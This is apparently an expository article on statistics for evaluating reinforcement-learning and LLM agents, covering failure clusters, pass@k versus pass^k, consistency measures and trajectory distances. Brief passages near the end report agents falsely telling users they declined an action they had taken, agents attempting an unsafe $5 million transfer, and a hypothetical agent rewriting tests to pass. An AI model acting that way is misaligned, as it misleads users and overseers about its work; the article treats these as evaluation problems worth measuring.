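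*RLDISCOVER* (2026), a paper on using a language model to invent learning algorithms, gives an example from the 200-step version. Each training run with one of the new algorithms either solved the task with a return of about −130 or failed with exactly −200. An early test with three seeds included two failures and had a mean of −178.6, while a test with ten seeds also included two failures but had a mean of −144.9. If the true failure rate is 20%, about one three-seed test in ten will have at least two failures. A low spread can also reflect consistent failure. The standard algorithm in the same comparison scored −200 on every seed, so its standard deviation was 0.

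Small groups of bad agents are easy to miss. On PuddleWorld, a navigation task, about 5% of DQN agents failed badly, so the chance that ten training runs include none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Patterson and colleagues show that in that case, error bands from the bootstrap, a popular method, are too narrow and too optimistic. The bootstrap draws n scores at random from the n observed ones, with repeats allowed, and calculates their mean, repeating this thousands of times to estimate how much the mean could vary. If none of the ten observed scores is a failure, no resampled set can contain one.

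Four kinds of confidence interval missed the true mean in this example. A more cautious kind included it but covered most of the possible values. About 30 runs were enough to estimate the mean accurately.

### Testing the alternatives on a breakfast robot

Researchers have proposed many other summaries, and a hypothetical robot from Flageat and colleagues is a good way to test them. Under policy A, the robot cooks the best breakfast ever made on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the other 15%, about once a week. Under policy B, it cooks a slightly less good breakfast every day. The expected returns are equal, but Flageat and colleagues think the user would probably prefer B. To simplify the calculations, let A score 1 in 85% of runs and 0 in 15%, and let B always score 0.85.

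The median is the middle score when the scores are in order, so A's median is 1. The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. All of A's failures are in the lowest quarter, so its interquartile mean is also 1. By either measure, A is better than B and as good as a robot that never burns anything.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures spread:

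MAD = median of |score − median score|

For A, this distance is 0 in 85% of runs, so the MAD is 0, the same as for B. The interquartile range, the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles, is also 0 for both policies.

Flageat and colleagues combine performance and spread in a lower confidence bound:

LCB = P − ασ

P is the policy's performance, σ is its spread, and the user chooses α according to how much the spread matters. Despite its name, this bound is not the lower end of a confidence interval, and it does not approach the mean as the number of runs grows. Flageat and colleagues normally use the mean for P and the MAD for σ. On the simplified robot, this gives both policies 0.85 for any α, so the bound can't separate them as it was meant to. For few rollouts, they recommend the median for P, but then A gets 1 and B gets 0.85.

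The bound works as intended when it uses the standard deviation, which Flageat and colleagues also tried in an appendix. A's standard deviation is √(0.85 × 0.15) = 0.357, so its bound is 0.85 − 0.357α, and B is better for any positive α.

A real robot's good breakfasts would vary a little, so A's MAD would be above 0, but it would mostly measure how the good breakfasts differ from each other. Something similar may have happened in the experiments by Flageat and colleagues, who trained with 10 seeds and ran each policy 256 times. One task was Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that starts from random positions. The popular algorithm SAC (soft actor-critic) had an average return of 7,269 and a MAD of 1.70. Evolution strategies, which improve a policy by trying random changes to its parameters, had a return of 5,306 and a MAD of 0.31. With α = 2,000, evolution strategies had the higher bound,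 4,627 against 3,646. A MAD of 1.70 means that half of a policy's rollouts were within 1.70 points of its median. The MAD would be the same whether the other half were slightly further away or included some bad falls.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, concentrates on the bad runs. It is the average of the worst scores, for example the worst 5%. For a chosen share q,

CVaR = average of all scores at or below the q-quantile

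where the q-quantile is the score that separates the lowest share q from the rest. A's worst 5% are all zeros, so its CVaR is 0, compared with 0.85 for B. Chan and colleagues apply this measure both to rollouts and to training runs. In their tests, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses the measure for rollouts of agents that defend computer networks.

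Tied scores can distort conditional value at risk (CVaR) when it is computed as the average of all scores at or below the q-quantile. Policy A scores 1 on 85% of runs and 0 on the rest. If q is 25%, the quantile is 1, so the formula averages every run and gives 0.85. The worst quarter of runs actually averages 0.40, because 15 out of every 25 are zeros. Sorting the runs by score and averaging exactly the lowest 25% avoids this error.

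A tolerance interval is a range that contains the scores of a chosen share of all possible runs, with a chosen level of confidence. An interval for the central 90% starts from the 5th and 95th percentiles of the observed scores and is widened to allow for the limited number of runs. With more runs, the interval approaches the true percentiles instead of shrinking to a point. For A, the interval extends from 0 to 1.

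A performance profile graphs the share of runs that score above each threshold. A's profile is flat at 85% for every threshold from 0 up to 1. B's stays at 100% until the threshold reaches 0.85, then drops to 0. When no score is negative, the area under the profile equals the mean score, so both areas are 0.85 even though the shapes differ.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.85 |
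| Median | 1 | 0.85 |
| Interquartile mean | 1 | 0.85 |
| MAD | 0 | 0 |
| Lower confidence bound with MAD, any α | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Standard deviation | 0.357 | 0 |
| Lower confidence bound with standard deviation, α = 1 | 0.493 | 0.85 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0 | 0.85 |
| 90% tolerance interval, many runs | 0 to 1 | 0.85 to 0.85 |
| Profile: share of runs above 0.80 | 85% | 100% |

The results depend on how common the failures are. If the robot burned the eggs on 24% of mornings, A's interquartile mean would still be 1. A's median and MAD would stay the same until failures reached half of all runs. The central 90% excludes failures that make up less than 5% of runs. The standard deviation and the profile change with any share of failures. The CVaR also falls as soon as any run fails, but it stays at 0 once 5% of runs fail, so it can't distinguish a robot that fails 5% of the time from one that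 fails 50% of the time.

### The case for leaving out extreme scores

The interquartile mean does badly on the breakfast robot, but Agarwal and colleagues recommended it for the different problem of comparing algorithms across many tasks with only a few runs of each. Researchers usually rescale Atari scores so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Two algorithms had rescaled scores above 50 on the game James Bond. In a benchmark of 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds about 0.9 to the overall mean, almost as much as playing every game at human level.

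The median across games avoids this, but an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. The median also varies a lot between experiments. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from these runs to imitate typical papers. The median needed 50 to 100 runs per game to be dependable. Even when they made one algorithm 25% better than another, it took 25 runs to establish the difference. The interquartile mean had much narrower confidence intervals. They calculate it over all runs of all games together, so the scores it leaves out come largely from the easiest and hardest games.

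Patterson and colleagues accept this use, but they object when researchers use the interquartile mean on a single task to get by with fewer runs. In nearly every environment they tested, a small share of DQN agents failed catastrophically. Some Lunar Lander agents flew away and collected penalties until the episode ran out of time. In Cliff World, some agents got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. These failures are a property of the algorithm, and anyone considering DQN would want to know about them. Patterson and colleagues add that scientists who exclude badly performing rats from maze experiments can point to genes known to cause poor performance, while reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable justification for excluding failed agents.

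The two positions are compatible, but pooling many tasks does not guarantee that failed runs count toward the average. The interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of scores, which can include disastrous runs on ordinary games as well as runs on nearly impossible ones. A high interquartile mean is therefore good evidence that an algorithm usually does well, but weak evidence that it is dependable. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles and publishing the score of every run, which would expose most of these failures.

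### Failures outside the error band

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) argue that many papers now report confidence intervals for the interquartile mean but neglect variation on individual tasks. They trained agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated robot tasks, using SAC and another popular algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization). About 68% of the resulting score distributions differed significantly from a bell curve on a standard statistical test. Some were lopsided and others had two peaks.

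On one task the agent has to swing a pendulum upright. About 30% of the PPO runs failed with scores near 0, and a band of one standard deviation around the mean did not reach them. The formula for the variance of a mixture explains why. Suppose a share w of runs score 0 and the rest score s. The mean is (1 − w)s and the standard deviation is s√(w(1 − w)), so the band excludes 0 if

1 − w > √(w(1 − w))

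This is true whenever w is between 0 and 1/2. So if the scores in both groups are tightly clustered and failures are a minority, a band of one standard deviation will always exclude the failures. For breakfast policy A, the band goes from 0.49 to 1.21, which leaves out the burnt eggs and includes impossible scores.

Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a percentage of the full range of scores. They also plot every run's learning curve and highlight those at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so readers see curves that agents actually followed. They consider tolerance intervals harder to interpret, and they consider performance profiles impractical when every pair of algorithm and task needs its own graph.

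Their measure is small when almost every run fails. They therefore compared four algorithms on only 21 of 48 tasks, leaving out the 27 where at least one algorithm had learned almost nothing even in its good runs. The average spread on the remaining tasks was 12% for TD-MPC, the steadiest algorithm, and 29% for PPO. They acknowledge that percentiles require enough runs, which is a problem when each run is very expensive, as with large language models.

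Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, encountered this problem with a 35-billion-parameter agent that operates websites from screenshots. On a replica of the job site Indeed, the agent wrongly treated the filter for remote jobs as already on, so it never clicked it. Sahu and Pandey retrained the agent and measured how often it clicked the filter on test screens where that was the right action. In an earlier draft, they had reported 0 out of 14 and concluded retraining could not fix the fault. They retracted that claim after training five copies with different seeds, which scored 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. They also trained the same configuration twice on another occasion and got 0.05 and 0.86.

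In ten training runs, the scores clustered around 0.09 (40% of runs) and 0.80 (60%). Three of the ten scored below 0.10, and Sahu and Pandey estimate a roughly 30% chance that a single run fails.

Sahu and Pandey used Hartigan's dip test to check whether there were really two peaks. The test finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest gap between their cumulative curves. The result was p = 0.07, meaning that data from a single-peaked distribution would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. They treat this as rejecting a single peak, but it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which describes a set of test environments for groups of learning agents, would exclude their claim. It allows a paper to claim two peaks only if the dip test gives p < 0.05, because readers tend to repeat a plausible explanation as if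 it were a fact.

Such a strict rule can miss a separate group when there are only ten runs. With five runs the same test gave p = 0.38, so it has little power in small samples, and a model with two groups fitted the ten scores clearly better than a model with one. The evidence for the failures is strong. When Sahu and Pandey restricted the test to the clearest screens, 7 of 23 trained copies failed almost completely. The failures probably form a separate group rather than the low end of a very wide one, but this is not yet established.

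Sahu and Pandey call the mean and standard deviation the wrong summary for these scores, but the interquartile mean they report, 0.56, also falls between the two groups. With 40% of runs in the low group, removing the lowest quarter still leaves some failures in the average. On a single task, then, the interquartile mean can mislead either by leaving out a failing group that makes up less than a quarter of the runs or by mixing a larger one with the successes. The reported 95% confidence interval, from 0.19 to 0.81, is at least wide enough to show that 0.56 is an unreliable estimate.

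Repeated tests of the same trained copy gave the same score, so these groups consist of copies, not rollouts, and a developer can discard a failed copy. A researcher who compares two methods with one training run each can't tell whether a difference in score comes from the methods or from variation between copies. Sahu and Pandey estimate that, with this much variation, a real improvement of 7.7 percentage points would look like a decline 33% to 44% of the time.

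### Equal returns from different behavior

Even a complete distribution contains only scores. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) observe that agents often reach the same return but behave very differently. In simulated walking, a small change to an agent's parameters can make its gait unstable. Jabs and colleagues measure this fragility by applying one more training update to the agent with a random batch of data, recording the return, and repeating the process from the same starting point with many other batches. A wide spread of returns means that a small update can sharply lower the return, even if the original agent scores well.

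One version of PPO aims to make agents less fragile by predicting a whole distribution of returns and applying a penalty when that distribution is lopsided or has heavy tails, meaning that extreme returns are relatively common. Tests covered four tasks with 10 seeds each. On Walker2D, a two-legged robot, the penalty for heavy tails reduced the standard deviation of the returns after an update from 799 to 196, with similar final performance. Predicting the distribution without a penalty increased it to 1,246. On HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO had the lowest standard deviation, 265, and the penalty for heavy tails raised it to 413. Measuring the spread of returns after an update can reveal a weakness that ordinary test scores miss, but a drop in return doesn't show whether the robot stumbled, froze or started hopping on one leg.

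Flageat and colleagues extend their approach from returns to behavior by measuring distances between rollouts. Evolution strategies again had an advantage, but a less consistent one than for returns.

Low-tail measures such as CVaR can also miss unwanted behavior that raises the score. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of its runs and gets the maximum score each time, the average of its worst 5% includes none of those runs. The performance profile includes them but counts them as successes.

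Even a full distribution doesn't show behavior that leaves the score unchanged, such as test-rewriting. A third breakfast policy, C, might leave the gas on after one breakfast in ten. If the score covered only the food and C scored 0.85 every morning, all its entries in the table would match B's.

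## Success rates over repeated runs in agent benchmarks

### One task, scored pass or fail

Most agent benchmarks record only whether each run passed or failed, and this limits what an average can hide. If an agent solves a task with probability p in each run, it fails with probability 1 − p, and there is no other possible outcome. As long as the runs are independent and p stays the same, p also determines the results of any number of runs. The probability of exactly c passes in n runs is

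P(c passes) = (n choose c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c)

where "n choose c" is the number of ways to pick c runs out of n. The two repeated-run measures for a single task follow directly:

pass^k = p × p × … × p (k times)

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − p) × … × (1 − p) (k times)

For example, an agent with p = 0.8 has a 51% chance of passing three times in a row and a 99% chance of passing at least once in three runs. Someone who knows p can throw away the list of passes and fails without losing information about outcomes.

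Averaging pass/fail results over runs of one task is harmless. Information disappears when an average pools tasks with different success rates, or when runs that behaved differently get the same pass/fail result.

### Two agents that score 50%

Pooling gives the same 50% score to an agent that always solves half the tasks (agent A) and one with an even chance on every task (agent B). On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the other measures separate them:

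| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass^3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| pass@3 | 50% | 87.5% |

Retrying doesn't help A, but it helps B a lot if someone can recognize a successful attempt. If a task counts as solved only when the agent succeeds three times in a row, A scores four times as high as B.

These agents are the two extremes. Among agents with the same pass@1, pass^k is lowest and pass@k is highest when every task has the same success rate, as for B. When every task has a rate of 0 or 1, both measures equal pass@1 for any k. If any task has a rate between 0 and 1, the gap between pass@k and pass^k grows with k, so a gap after ten runs is not comparable to a gap after three.

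Comparing totals from repeated runs of the whole benchmark is a poor way to tell A from B. A's total is 50 every time, while B's has a standard deviation of 5 tasks, which is noticeable. But on a benchmark of 10,000 tasks, B's score would vary by only about half a percentage point, because lucky and unlucky results on different tasks cancel out.

In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites and other software, GPT-5 mini attempted 278 tasks twice, working from screenshots, and passed 52.5% both times. Yet 48 of the tasks (17.3%) changed outcome between runs. Since the totals were equal, 24 must have gone from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass. The agent passed 146 tasks in each run but only 122 in both.

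### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate these measures from a limited number of runs. Suppose they run each task n times and the agent passes c of those runs. Replacing p with c/n gives an estimate of pass^k that is too high on average. With three runs of each task, agent B's estimated pass^3 would average 25%, twice the true value.

The standard estimators, which Bjarnason and colleagues use, count combinations of runs instead:

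pass^k = average over tasks of (c choose k) / (n choose k)

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

The first formula gives the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run passed. If an agent passes 6 of 10 runs, there are 120 possible sets of three runs, and 20 of them contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%. Only 4 of the 120 sets contain no pass, so the estimate of pass@3 is 116/120, or 97%.

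*Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017), a statistics paper, explains why this works, using coins with unknown biases. Suppose any k tosses of a coin score 1 if they all come up heads and 0 otherwise. The average score equals the probability of k heads in a row, and averaging over every set of k tosses reduces noise while keeping the estimate correct on average. When k equals n, the estimate of pass^k is the share of tasks that the agent passed every time. The formulas don't work when k is larger than n.

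### What repeated runs have shown

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of the 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories. A researcher who ran a combination only once could have published any of its ten scores. The highest and lowest of those scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

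Many papers report improvements of two or three points from single runs. If the standard deviation of an agent's score is 1.5 points, as it was for several configurations, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Two runs of the same agent would therefore differ by more than two points about a third of the time.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the scores more stable and could lower them. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 with a minimal scaffold and 20.4% at temperature 0. The standard deviation was 1.0 percentage point at both temperatures.

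Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied a deployed system that answers questions about software products by searching the documentation. They asked it 739 questions ten times each, and counted a run as a success if it retrieved the page known to contain the answer. The system found the page in 61.5% of runs. It found it at least once for 69.4% of questions, and in all ten runs for 50.9%. So for 18.5% of questions, it found the page in some runs but not others. Retrieving the page is only a rough measure of success, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, because an answer can be correct without that page or wrong despite it.

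Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested whether agents know when not to act. Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is an ordinary request, and the other has a single change, such as contradictory instructions, that means the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent passes a pair only if it acts in the first case and holds back in the second. GPT-5.5 went through the benchmark three times and scored 52.6%, 53.5% and 55.1%, a range of only 2.5 points. Behind these stable scores were 88 pairs that it always failed, 113 that it always passed and 50 that it passed once or twice. (The other pairs lacked three valid runs.)

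Kimi K2.5 always failed 119 pairs, always passed 51 and had mixed results on 85. It was less stable than GPT-5.5, even though only Kimi ran at temperature 0. Both models were less stable on tasks that called for restraint than on ordinary requests. GPT-5.5 had mixed results on 16.2% of the restraint tasks and 9.6% of the ordinary ones.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks had at least one pass in five runs, but only 12 of them passed every time. The variation in scores was concentrated in some of the tasks. The standard deviation across repeats was 0.007 for the median task and 0.350 for the tasks with varying results.

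*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) used OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a desktop computer. GPT-5 with the Agent S3 scaffold solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% every time.

The table below collects these results. Its last column shows what pass^k would be if the agent, like B, had the same success rate on every task.

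| Agent and test | k | pass@1 | pass@k | pass^k | pass^k with equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| Documentation search | 10 | 61.5% | 69.4% | 50.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5, acting and abstaining | 3 | 55.1% | 64.9% | 45.0% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5, acting and abstaining | 3 | 35.4% | 53.3% | 20.0% | 4.4% |
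| GPT-5 with Agent S3, OSWorld | 10 | 58% | 78% | 36% | 0.4% |

The figures for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.5 come from the counts of pairs with three valid runs, and the pass@1 for OSWorld comes from a test with three runs per task. All six agents are between A and B. Multiplying the average success rate by itself would therefore greatly understate their dependability, while assuming that a solved task stays solved would overstate it.

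### Why results change between runs

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried to find out where the unreliability comes from. They compared each agent's results on the same tasks before and after a change. Let b be the number of tasks that the agent began to solve in every run, and c the number that it stopped solving in every run. McNemar's test checks whether the two differ by more than chance would explain:

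χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A large value means the changes went mostly in one direction. This test does not count a task that goes from one success in three runs to two, so they also compared the number of successes on each task using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

Researchers tested whether random sampling was the main cause of the variation between runs by removing it from three smaller models. They used temperature 0 and routines that prevent the rounding differences caused by server batching. Removing the main cause should have helped every agent. OpenCUA's pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% and UI-TARS-1.5's from 15.2% to 20.5%, but Qwen's fell from 22.2% to 16.6%. All three still had a lower pass^3 than pass@1, so sampling was not the only source of variation.

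Clearer instructions had a more consistent effect. On OSWorld, an instruction can have several reasonable interpretations, only one of which satisfies the grading script. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to make the criteria explicit, GPT-5's pass@1 rose from 57.6% to 68.1% and its pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also improved on both measures. Kimi 2.5 had significantly more successes per task, but the number of tasks it solved every time didn't rise significantly.

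This suggests that some of the apparent unreliability comes from sensible choices that the grader happened to reject. But the researchers used the grading scripts to write the clarifications, so the gains may partly come from telling agents what the grader checks. Real users have no grading script to consult, although an agent could ask them questions.

### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues intend their measure of outcome consistency to be separate from the success rate. For a task with success rate p, it is

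O = (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

The variance of a pass/fail result is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, so O is 1 minus the variance as a share of its maximum. O is 1 when the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 when it passes with probability 1/2. Averaged over tasks, O is 1 for agent A and 0 for agent B.

It also has a simple interpretation in terms of pairs of runs. Two runs of a task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so

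O = 1 − 2 × (chance that two runs disagree)

On ComponentBench, GPT-5 mini's two runs disagreed on 17.3% of tasks, which gives an estimated outcome consistency of about 0.65.

Estimating O by putting the observed success rate into (2p − 1)² makes agents look too consistent. Suppose an agent has an even chance on a task, so the true value is 0, and evaluators run the task five times. The possible results are:

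- 0 or 5 passes, with probability 2/32, for which the formula gives 1
- 1 or 4 passes, with probability 10/32, for which it gives 0.36
- 2 or 3 passes, with probability 20/32, for which it gives 0.04

The average is 0.0625 + 0.1125 + 0.025 = 0.2. Adding more tasks doesn't help, because every task has the same upward bias. With K runs per task, the expected estimate is

O + (1 − O)/K

and solving for O gives a correction:

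corrected O = (K × estimate − 1) / (K − 1)

With five runs, an estimate of 0.2 becomes 0, and an estimate of 0.6 becomes 0.5.

The published version of Rabanser and colleagues' paper does not make this correction, but it fixes a different mistake in an earlier preprint, which divided the sample variance by the observed p(1 − p). That ratio is the same for every task with mixed results, given a fixed number of runs. With five runs, the preprint's formula would therefore give −0.25 to any such task, whether the agent passed it once or four times.

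The missing correction has little effect on their main comparison. They ran 15 models five times per task, so the bias shrinks the differences between models but should not change their ranking. They conclude that outcome consistency is low even for the newest models, and the true values would be lower still. But comparing their results with those of a study that used a different number of runs would be misleading.

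The tests used 165 questions from GAIA, which requires web browsing and file handling, and the 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench that remained after 24 with errors were removed. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. *Key Findings*, a summary on the project's website, also reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model.

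An agent that fails every task has a perfect outcome consistency of 1, so a high score isn't necessarily good. The measure also depends partly on the success rate. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64, and one with a 50% chance scores 0, although in both cases which tasks fail is purely random. Reports of outcome consistency therefore have to include pass@1 as well. For anyone who needs repeated success, pass^k is easier to interpret.

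### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend another measure, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which researchers in psychology and medicine use to check whether repeated measurements agree. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

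The ICC divides variance in the same way as for a mixture of behavioral modes, with tasks in place of modes. For pass/fail results, the between-task variance is the variance of the success rates, and the within-task variance is the average of p(1 − p). They always sum to M(1 − M), where M is pass@1. Agent A has an ICC of 1, because all the variation is between tasks, and B has an ICC of 0.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents up to 64 times per question on GAIA and on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 6.6% and an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.304, so about 70% of the variation came from chance differences between runs on the same question. GPT-5 with web search had an accuracy of 44.2% and an ICC of 0.629.

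Estimates of the ICC, like those of outcome consistency, can be too high when there are few runs. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.382 with four, 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues attribute this to regression to the mean and recommend at least 32 runs for such questions. But they calculate the between-task variance from each question's average over T runs, which inflates it by the within-task variance divided by T. If the true ICC were 0.30, this alone would raise the estimate to about 0.40 with four runs and 0.36 with eight, close to what they found. Subtracting the excess would remove most of the bias, so fewer than 32 runs may be enough.

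They also argue that a higher accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC improves too, but their FRAMES results are a good reason to doubt this rule. GPT-5 with search had an accuracy of 77.3% and an ICC of 0.496, while GPT-4o with search had 63.5% and 0.735, so by this rule a developer should hesitate to switch to GPT-5. GPT-5's results did vary more, but it was still more likely to answer correctly twice in a row. That probability, pass^2, equals pass@1 minus the within-task variance, and the published figures imply that it was about 68% for GPT-5 and 57% for GPT-4o.

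The ICC can mislead in this way because it depends on how much the success rate varies between tasks. An agent with a 95% chance of success on every task has a pass^3 of 86%, but its ICC is 0, the same as agent B's, because its success rate doesn't vary between tasks.

### What a few runs per task can't reveal

With a fixed budget, the most precise estimate of average performance comes from more tasks and fewer runs of each. If n tasks, drawn at random from a large collection, each get T runs, the variance of the average is

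between-task variance / n + within-task variance / (nT)

The budget fixes the total number of runs, nT, so only the first term can shrink, which it does as n grows. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that when the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. The standard error is lowest when each task is run only once, but agents A and B are then impossible to tell apart.

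Two runs per task would separate A from B but not every pair of agents. Consider two more:

- Agent C has a success rate of 25% on half the tasks and 75% on the other half.
- Agent D always solves 20% of the tasks and has a success rate of 37.5% on the rest.

C and D both have a pass@1 of 50%. With two runs per task, both are expected to pass twice on 31.25% of tasks, once on 37.5% and never on 31.25%, so even a million tasks with two runs each could not distinguish them. Yet C's pass^10 is 3% and D's is 20%.

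The reason is that the results of K runs depend on the success rates only through a few averages. The expected share of tasks with j passes out of K is

(K choose j) × average of p^j × (1 − p)^(K − j)

Multiplying out the brackets leaves only powers of p up to the K-th, so the results depend only on the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^K. These averages are the first K moments of the distribution of success rates, and they equal pass^1 through pass^K. *Learning Populations of Parameters* proves the general result for coins. More tasks make the estimates of the first K moments more precise but add no information about the higher ones. The known moments still limit the higher ones, and C and D show how wide those limits can be.

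To go further, researchers have to assume a shape for the distribution of success rates. A common choice is the beta distribution, which has a mean μ and a concentration κ. When κ is large, all the success rates are close to μ, as for agent B. When κ is close to 0, nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1, as for agent A. If each task draws its success rate from this distribution and then produces n pass/fail results, the number of passes follows a beta-binomial distribution, with variance

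nμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1)]

If every task had the same success rate, the distribution would be binomial and its variance would be only the part before the brackets. Statisticians call variation beyond what the binomial predicts overdispersion. The formula has the same form as the one for correlated runs, with a correlation of 1/(κ + 1), which is also the ICC. A pass on a task suggests that the task is easy for this agent, so another pass on it is more likely.

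Fitting a beta distribution means assuming the higher moments rather than measuring them. To match the two-run results of C and D, the distribution needs a mean of 0.5 and a concentration of 3, which predicts a pass^10 of about 6%. This is twice the true value for C and less than a third of the true value for D, and the data from two runs cannot reveal either error.

*Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, combines a beta-binomial model with the Rasch model, which gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty and predicts the success rate from the difference between them. The beta-binomial part lets success rates vary around that prediction, by an amount set by a single parameter, κ. With this variation allowed, the model fitted the results much better on both AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. The ranking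 of agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty, which matters most when two agents are close.

Some overdispersion of this kind may arise because a task suits one agent unusually well, which will still be true in later runs, and some because runs made at about the same time share conditions such as a busy server or a changed website. These two causes are hard to tell apart with a single batch of runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports results that hint at the second. In one set of repeated runs, Claude Sonnet's results varied on 25.3% of 87 tasks. In a separate set, with the same configuration and 50 of those tasks, they varied on 46.0%, or 23 tasks. A random selection of 50 tasks should have included about 13 with varying results.

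If conditions change between batches of runs, the success rate no longer determines the chance of repeated success, even for a single task. Suppose an agent always solves a task on half of all days and always fails it on the others. Its long-run success rate is 50%, but its chance of passing all three runs on the same day is also 50%, instead of the 12.5% expected if the runs were independent. Spreading the runs over several days would reveal this.

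### Successes of different kinds

All of these measures are calculated from passes and fails, so an agent can score higher by passing in a bad way. Suppose a coding agent repairs a particular bug in 60% of its runs and gives up in the other 40%. Its outcome consistency on this task is 0.04, and its chance of passing ten times in a row (pass^10) is 0.6%. If it rewrote the tests to make them pass instead of giving up, its success rate, outcome consistency and pass^10 would all rise to 100%, although it would still repair the bug in only 60% of its runs.

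Nearly equal success rates can also hide smaller differences. Gupta and colleagues compared their documentation system with a simpler one that searches once and then answers. The two found the right page almost equally often, in 61.5% and 61.8% of runs. But a language model judge rated the documentation system's answers more complete (97.0% against 74.4%) and less well supported by the retrieved documents (82.9% against 95.7%). The researchers did not check the judge's ratings against human ratings, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

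An agent can succeed repeatedly at a hard task without working steadily. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) compares agents that operate graphical interfaces. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 64%, but the lowest reported score for recovering from its own mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues measure trajectory consistency and safety separately because outcomes alone are not enough.

Failed runs also differ from one another. When an agent in the tests by Liu and colleagues failed a run that called for restraint, it most often went ahead and confidently presented a wrong result. Almost as often, it stopped without explaining why. In 2.6% of all runs that called for restraint, it carried out the action and then told the user that it had declined. All three failures lower the pass rate equally, though only the last combines a possibly irreversible action with a false assurance.

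One of their tasks asked for a transfer of $5 million from a personal bank account. GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all tried to send the money, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account held $4,825.33. A grader that checked only the final balance would have missed these attempts, no matter how many times the test was run.

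## Trajectory distances and clustering

The agents that tried to send $5 million left the same account balance as an agent that never tried. To tell such runs apart, researchers have to compare trajectories. They turn each run into data and calculate the distance between every pair of runs. They can average these distances to get a consistency score or use them to sort the runs into groups. An average distance can hide a less common behavior, just as an average score can. Sorting the runs can reveal that behavior, but it can also produce groups that don't reflect real differences in what the agent did.

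### From two runs to a distance

Researchers start by reducing each trajectory to the features they want to compare. The simplest way is to count how often the agent took each kind of action. An ordered list of tool names keeps the sequence but leaves out what the agent did with each tool. For a simulated robot, researchers can use its physical state at each moment, such as its position and speed. For text, they can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network calculates so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

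Jensen-Shannon divergence compares action counts. If p and q are the shares of each action in two runs, and m is the average of p and q, then

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

where the sums go over all kinds of action. The result is 0 if the runs used every action in the same proportions and 1 if they had no action in common. Order makes no difference.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into another. Researchers usually divide it by the length of the longer sequence, so that it also lies between 0 and 1.

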